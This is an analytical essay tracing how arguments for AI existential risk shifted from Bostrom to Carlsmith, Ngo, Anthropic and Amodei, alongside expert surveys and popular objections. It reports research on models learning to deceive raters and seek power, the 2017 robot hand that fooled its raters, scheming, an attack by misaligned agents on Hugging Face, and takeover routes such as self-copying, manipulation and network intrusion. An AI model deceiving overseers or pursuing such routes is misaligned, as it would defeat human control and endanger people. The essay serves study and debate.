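Carlsmith's argument leaves out Bostrom's premises that AI ability would rise very fast and that a single system would become dominant. Carlsmith wrote that an intelligence explosion would increase the risk, but in his argument many systems could cause the catastrophe together. He also added steps that Bostrom largely skipped, explaining why anyone would deploy a dangerous system and why people would fail to contain the damage.

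Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities to the claims that alignment would be difficult and that serious damage would grow into a total loss of human power. If both were certain, his overall estimate would rise from 5 to 32 percent. His estimates were unusually helpful to critics because they showed where an advocate thought the argument was weakest.

His definition of capability also avoids part of Kelly and Chollet's objection. It requires an AI to be better than people at particular tasks, so it doesn't matter whether intelligence is a single quantity.

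### Goals that come from training

Carlsmith's third step still needed a reason to expect that training would produce bad goals. Richard Ngo offered one in August 2022 in "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", and he published a heavily revised version with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann in January 2023. In the debate about coherence, Ngo had doubted that utility theory reveals much about real machines. The paper's argument relied instead on how developers train them.

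The three researchers argued that human-level AI trained like the best models of the time could learn to deceive people to get more reward. It could also learn goals that carried over to situations unlike its training, and seek power to achieve them.

A simple form of the first problem had already appeared in a 2017 experiment, in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The program did not understand that it was fooling anyone, whereas the paper was concerned with a system that has learned what its raters can and cannot see and chooses its behaviour accordingly.

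This supported Bostrom's fourth premise in a way the orthogonality thesis could not. It also made the argument easier to attack, because researchers can use existing networks to test claims about training.

By this time the argument no longer depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The first argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* closely resembles Grace's three steps and includes no claim about how quickly AI improves.

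### Self-improvement returns

In 2025 several advocates put rapid growth in AI capabilities back at the centre of the argument, including in the AI 2027 scenario, published in April. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published the same year, argued that even if developers solved alignment, an explosion would bring dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and races to grab resources beyond Earth. In 2014 advocates had mainly described the explosion as a way for an AI with bad goals to become unbeatable. One reader objected that the 2025 paper assumes people can control a superintelligence, which nobody has established.

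*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists misuse, great-power war and permanent authoritarian rule, alongside loss of control, as dangers on a default path that is highly likely to lead to catastrophe. In 2019, Adamczewski had found that people who raised such dangers rarely described harms on that scale.

Some restatements did not depend on an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book treated it as one of several routes to superhuman AI. *The Problem*, also from MIRI, argues that an AI able to do everything the smartest people can do should not be expected to stay at their level, because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This supports the claim that AI will go far past human ability, but it doesn't establish how fast the rest of the world would change.

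AI developers then began to describe self-improvement as a danger in their own work. In December 2025 OpenAI called it potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic followed on 4 June 2026 with a much longer statement, *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark.

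Favaro and Clark reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. They wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, and they described three possible futures. In the first, which they thought unlikely, progress might stall. In the second, AI might do most of the development work while people still chose the direction and judged the results. They thought the evidence pointed to this future. In the third, AI might take over development completely.

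They were least certain about alignment if AI took over AI development completely. They thought the rare faults in today's models might compound as each model built the next, until people lost control. Or the models might be aligned well enough to solve problems that people hadn't, or wise enough to stop.

As an invented example, suppose today's model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. If each model passes on double its own rate of misbehaviour to the next, the rate reaches about one task in ten after ten generations. If each model instead passes on half its own rate, the rate falls to about one in ten million. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and Favaro and Clark warned that people might be unable to build the tools to find out.

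In this version of the argument, the self-improvement process that makes AI more capable also affects its goals, a connection missing from Bostrom's equation. Favaro and Clark also accepted much of what Chollet and Thorstad had written about bottlenecks. Human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Favaro and Clark expected the outside world to slow the effects of even a fully automated lab.

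### Amodei's version

Three months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. This seems to contradict his own company's June statement, largely because he applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to a process that people still directed.

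His second reason for alarm was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Unlike the threat Bostrom described, this one comes from many agents working together.

Earlier in 2026 Amodei had also criticised the older case for tacitly assuming that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Commenters on *On the Adolescence of Technology* disagreed, and one called that claim a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. They have a point, since the coherence argument was meant to establish something like it. But Shah's objection to that argument still holds, so Amodei had good reason not to rely on it.

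Amodei did not accept Bostrom's conclusion either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of developers and governments, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he now distinguished AI that assists with development from full recursive self-improvement. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work.

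Amodei promised that Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, which he called a small first step. The mathematician Olle Häggström considered this absurdly weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop, not just slow down. Waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models adds only 84 days in total. If self-improvement is as dangerous as Amodei says, that is very little time to find and fix a problem. However, Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

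By November the idea had reached a general audience in a simpler form. *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), from the American radio programme Marketplace, described self-improvement as AI building itself and so causing an explosion in capabilities. Favaro and Clark had treated whether AI could build itself and whether progress would be rapid as separate questions, because a shortage of chips could keep progress slow even if an AI designed its successor. A critic of the popular version may therefore be attacking a stronger claim than the developers made.

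### Changed minds or changed emphasis

People were already arguing in 2019 about whether such changes were real. In the discussion below his essay separating the various arguments for AI safety work, Ngo listed four changes he thought had happened over the previous decade: people worried more about getting an AI to adopt the goal its developers intended; they wrote less about self-improvement and more about what would happen as hardware grew; they took more interest in aligning ordinary machine-learning systems; and they had begun to criticise the coherence argument. He added that he was a newcomer and might be wrong.

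Ngo suggested three explanations for the change in arguments. New people might have joined because of the old arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own. The original advocates might have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis might have changed, because readers had misunderstood those advocates or the advocates had overstated some of their beliefs.

Ngo thought either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Someone replied that even an important field would have some turnover of this kind, so only an unusual amount should count against it. Ngo said he had found more changes than he expected, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

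One early participant thought the suspicion was unfair to people like Yudkowsky. He said they had considered many dangers from the start and had concentrated on a single dominant AI partly because they feared that a world of competing AIs would also end badly. Another commenter agreed that the change was mostly one of emphasis, but attributed it to the success of narrow AI systems. If an AI needs 500 separate abilities to take over the world, people probably can't build them all, so the argument depends on an AI that improves itself. If it needs only five, people might build them directly.

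As that explanation shows, a change of emphasis can still be a response to evidence. But emphasis alone doesn't explain every change. Bostrom argued at length for a fast transition, so readers did not invent that part of his case. The idea of new voices fits Christiano and Grace better, although they were hardly newcomers in 2019. A reader of Adamczewski's study similarly suggested that people worried about misuse had probably existed in 2010 too, and that the AI safety community had since widened to include them.

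Amodei more clearly changed his mind, at least about what to do. He had worked on AI risk since 2016. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them, but that the events of the previous few months had convinced him it now made sense.

### Which came first

The table pairs each objection with a restatement of the argument that made the disputed premise unnecessary, replaced it or relied on it more heavily.

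| Critic | Premise attacked | Matching restatement | The objection came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam and Hanson, 2014 | Runaway self-improvement by one project | Christiano, March 2019: no longer required | Before |
| Kelly and Chollet, 2017 | Intelligence as a single quantity | Carlsmith, April 2021: replaced by particular tasks | Before |
| Shah, 2018 | Intelligence alone implies goals | Ngo, August 2022: goals come from training | Before |
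| Garfinkel, 2018 | A sudden jump | Christiano, March 2019: no longer required | Before |
| Grace, 2022 | Strong goals and fragile values | Carlsmith, April 2021: power-seeking goals made central | After |
| Thorstad, 2022 | Intelligence explosion | Carlsmith, April 2021: no longer required | After |
| Belrose and Pope, February 2024 | Counting argument for scheming | Carlsmith, November 2023: set out in full | After |
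| Barnett and colleagues, November 2025 | Alien motives | Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025: made central | After |
| El Louadi, November 2025 | Intelligence explosion | AI 2027, April 2025: made central | After |
| Naam, September 2026 | Runaway self-improvement | Anthropic, June 2026: given more weight | After |

Matching objections with restatements involves some judgement, and the order of two texts doesn't prove that one caused the other. Still, every objection up to 2018 came before its matching restatement, so those critics can't have been reacting to it, though advocates may in some cases have been reacting to the critics. Garfinkel helped shape Adamczewski's study, and Shah's post started a public debate that Ngo joined. There is no similar sign that Carlsmith defined capability by tasks because of Kelly or Chollet, and Christiano had his own doubts in 2014 about a sudden jump.

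From 2022 onwards, each objection came after the matching restatement of the argument, but was not always a response to it. Belrose and Pope and both 2025 critiques responded to texts that had just appeared. Thorstad instead responded to older arguments by Chalmers and Bostrom, although Carlsmith had made an argument a year and a half earlier that did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

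## What surveys and reviews show beyond these cases

Most people who doubt the AI risk argument never write criticisms like these eight, and their reasons may be different, but some of them answer surveys. Grace has led AI Impacts' survey of machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It is the most useful survey here because it has repeatedly included questions about the intelligence explosion.

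### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Respondents read a short argument and judge how likely it is to be "broadly correct". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the first part, that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the rest, that this feedback loop could, in "less than 5 years", make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

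*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first results, from 2016. Twelve percent of respondents thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. In his 2017 essay, Chollet quoted these results as 29 percent who found the argument likely or highly likely and 21 percent who considered it a serious possibility. The other half doubted the argument, as Chollet did, and "quite unlikely" was the most common answer.

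The table shows the later answers alongside the researchers' combined forecast of when machines will have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the series.

| Survey | Answers to the explosion question | Median answer | Share saying "about even" or higher | Forecast for machines doing every task |
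|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 232 | 41–60% | 50 or 51% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 386 | 41–60% | 54% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 299 | 41–60% | more than half | 2047 |

The 2016 percentages add up to 50, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* puts the total at 51, probably because of rounding. Doubt fell by only 3 or 4 points between 2016 and 2022. With this many answers, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 8 points, so doubt may not have changed.

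*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the results "remarkably stable", but the median is a crude measure of stability. In 2016, another 21 percent of respondents could have moved up to "likely" before the median left the middle range. The median also doesn't show how divided respondents were. Only about a fifth chose the middle range.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task moved twelve years earlier. Severin Field, in a survey discussed below, links the change in their view of AI progress to the release of ChatGPT. New evidence seems to have persuaded many researchers that such machines would come sooner, but there is no sign of a similar change in what they expected to happen once the machines arrived.

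Prominent critics shifted their attention from the growth premise to the premise about goals between 2016 and 2022. Doubt about the growth premise did not fall noticeably in the survey, as it should have if the critics had shifted because experts in general had come to accept it. The shift therefore probably had more to do with the essayists themselves or the arguments they were answering. But the survey doesn't show which premise most researchers thought weakest, because it had no question comparing the premises.

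### What a "likely" answer commits someone to

A respondent could agree with the argument in the question without accepting Bostrom's second premise, because the question is about the speed of technological progress in general, not about one system leaving everyone else behind. Hanson, for example, rejected a local explosion but predicted that the world economy would eventually double in a year or less, so he might well have answered "likely".

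AI Impacts asked other respondents how technological progress would change after machines can do every task. In 2016 the median respondent saw a 20 percent chance that it would increase dramatically within two years, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. The thirty-year figure was again 80 percent in the 2022 survey, which gave a tenfold increase as an example of "dramatically". The answer to the five-year question, about an even chance of a tenfold increase, falls between the two-year and thirty-year figures.

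The five-year figure is less comparable than the others because the argument is only that the feedback loop *could* have this effect, and someone might accept that but still expect it not to happen. But the answers for two and thirty years suggest that the typical respondent expected AI to transform the pace of technology, but not overnight. That is closer to what Noah Smith expected in 2026 than to Bostrom's faster scenarios.

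### Who answered

AI Impacts invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences until 2023, when it added four other publication venues, so a small change in the answers could come from a change in who was invited. Most invited researchers also don't reply; in 2023, 15 percent did. At that response rate, if half of those who reply agree with a statement, the share of all invited researchers who would agree could in principle be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 percent.

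The true range is probably much narrower. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, pointing out that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and that 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar outcome as everyone else, 5 percent. These are good reasons to doubt that worried researchers produced the survey's headline result on extinction. They are less direct evidence about the explosion question, because opinions about growth could have a different effect on who replies.

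The surveys also don't follow the same people over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that did contact some of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined forecast for human-level machines moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The forecast from the 2019 respondents overall was 2060. This result doesn't concern the explosion question, but it shows how uncertain comparisons between small groups of researchers can be.

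AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, about 10 percent, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved earlier again, to 2042, and the median probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 5 to 10 percent. Portfolio gives no result for the explosion question, so the comparison here ends in 2023. Grace may well have asked it again, since she says the questions have stayed almost identical.

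Even an answer from December 2024 would predate AI 2027, Naam's 2026 essays and METR's investigation at Anthropic. The survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences Grace draws on. These researchers have the most direct experience of AI speeding up AI research, but they also have a financial interest in how people see it.

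### Smaller studies from 2026

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The study defines an explosion as a loop that produces exponential growth. Thorstad's definition is stricter, so a researcher could accept that an explosion in the study's sense is possible and still agree with him that the singularity hypothesis lacks support.

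In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26 percent thought recursive self-improvement already existed, another 21 percent expected it within two years, and 3 percent said it would never happen. The poll counted an AI as recursively self-improving if it helps to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human help. Favaro and Clark's definition is stricter and requires an AI to build its successor with no human help.

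The sample is too small, and its recruitment too unclear, to support many conclusions about researchers in general. But the respondents seem to have conceded, as Naam did in 2026, that AI will be able to improve itself. The poll was about when self-improvement will begin, so it doesn't test his remaining objection, that the improvement won't become a runaway process.

### Whether experts know the argument

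In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts to find out why their estimates of the risk differ so much. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to core AI safety concepts.

This affects how to read the other surveys, because someone who has never come across instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis can still think the risk is small but can hardly name either idea as the argument's weak point. Most of the critics in the eight cases had read the argument closely, so they are unusual even among experts.

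The finding doesn't establish that experts would worry more if they read more, because people who already find the danger implausible have less reason to read about it. Someone who doesn't know a term may also still be right about how neural networks behave. Field mentions earlier research in which machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to more philosophical writing. If so, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's argument about training had a better chance of reaching them than Bostrom's book did.

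### Three popular objections

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, studied objections from newspapers, interviews and social media. They reconstructed three.

The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and biased decisions. It is a criticism of the attention the risk receives, so it could be right even if every premise of the 2014 argument were true. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this distraction. For example, California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the argument would lead us to expect.

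The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, malice and believing the hype. If so, reducing those failings would be enough, and research on AI takeovers would need few resources. This is mainly an objection to how people spend money and effort, though it comes close to denying that an AI's own goals could be the problem. Swoboda and colleagues replied that if every mistake with AI counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty is empty. If defenders instead specify which failings matter most, they may have to study takeovers.

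The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument grants that a superintelligent AI might exist and have goals that conflict with ours, but holds that people could stop it. It therefore denies the third premise of the 2014 argument, that one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one." Others have argued that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without human labor, or that people would notice an attack and turn the computers off.

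Swoboda and colleagues answered that a superintelligence could earn money, manipulate people, break into networks and copy itself, so anyone hoping to stop it should act before it exists. They doubted that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop, since no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works there.)

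Their answer is convincing for an AI that already outperforms people at nearly everything, but less so for the systems that might come first. Garfinkel expected people to encounter many weaker and clumsier systems before then, and each would be another chance to intervene. The checkpoints argument is therefore much stronger if progress is gradual, although OpenAI's delay in discovering the attack on Hugging Face shows that people may not notice problems promptly.

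### Did public debate follow the same sequence?

There is little sign of this change before 2026. Most of the popular criticism that Swoboda and colleagues cite dates from 2023 and 2024, when Thorstad was disputing claims about growth and Belrose and Pope were disputing claims about training. The popular critics mostly said that the subject got too much attention (the distraction argument) or that people would stay in control. Thorstad also made the distraction argument in a blog post in March 2024, two months before his paper on the singularity appeared in a journal. So the same critic could raise different objections at around the same time, depending on where he was writing.

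Swoboda and colleagues chose the arguments they believed were most popular and did not count how often each one appeared, which limits this evidence. Their introduction includes an objection that none of the three arguments covers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which denies the fourth premise. In the same answer, she complained that the focus on extinction takes attention from more important things.

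People can also think the risk is serious but prefer to talk about something else. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a comparable loss of power. But 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. So when critics object to how much attention extinction gets, that is only weak evidence that they reject any of the argument's premises.

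*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, whose author disclaims any expertise, reports a poll of the British public in which people who put the risk below 1 percent gave their reasons. The most common, given by 61 percent of them, was that something else would destroy civilisation first, an argument on which none of the eight critics based their case. Another 35 percent said that AI wouldn't want to defeat humanity, and 34 percent said that it couldn't.

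Prominent advocates may be unrepresentative too. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admitted that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to take part.

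By November 2026 the dispute about self-improvement had reached general readers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with a warning from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, that the intelligence explosion now seems likely in 2027. It reports that some people who used to be more sceptical have partly changed their minds. It also quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's report on Anthropic "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.
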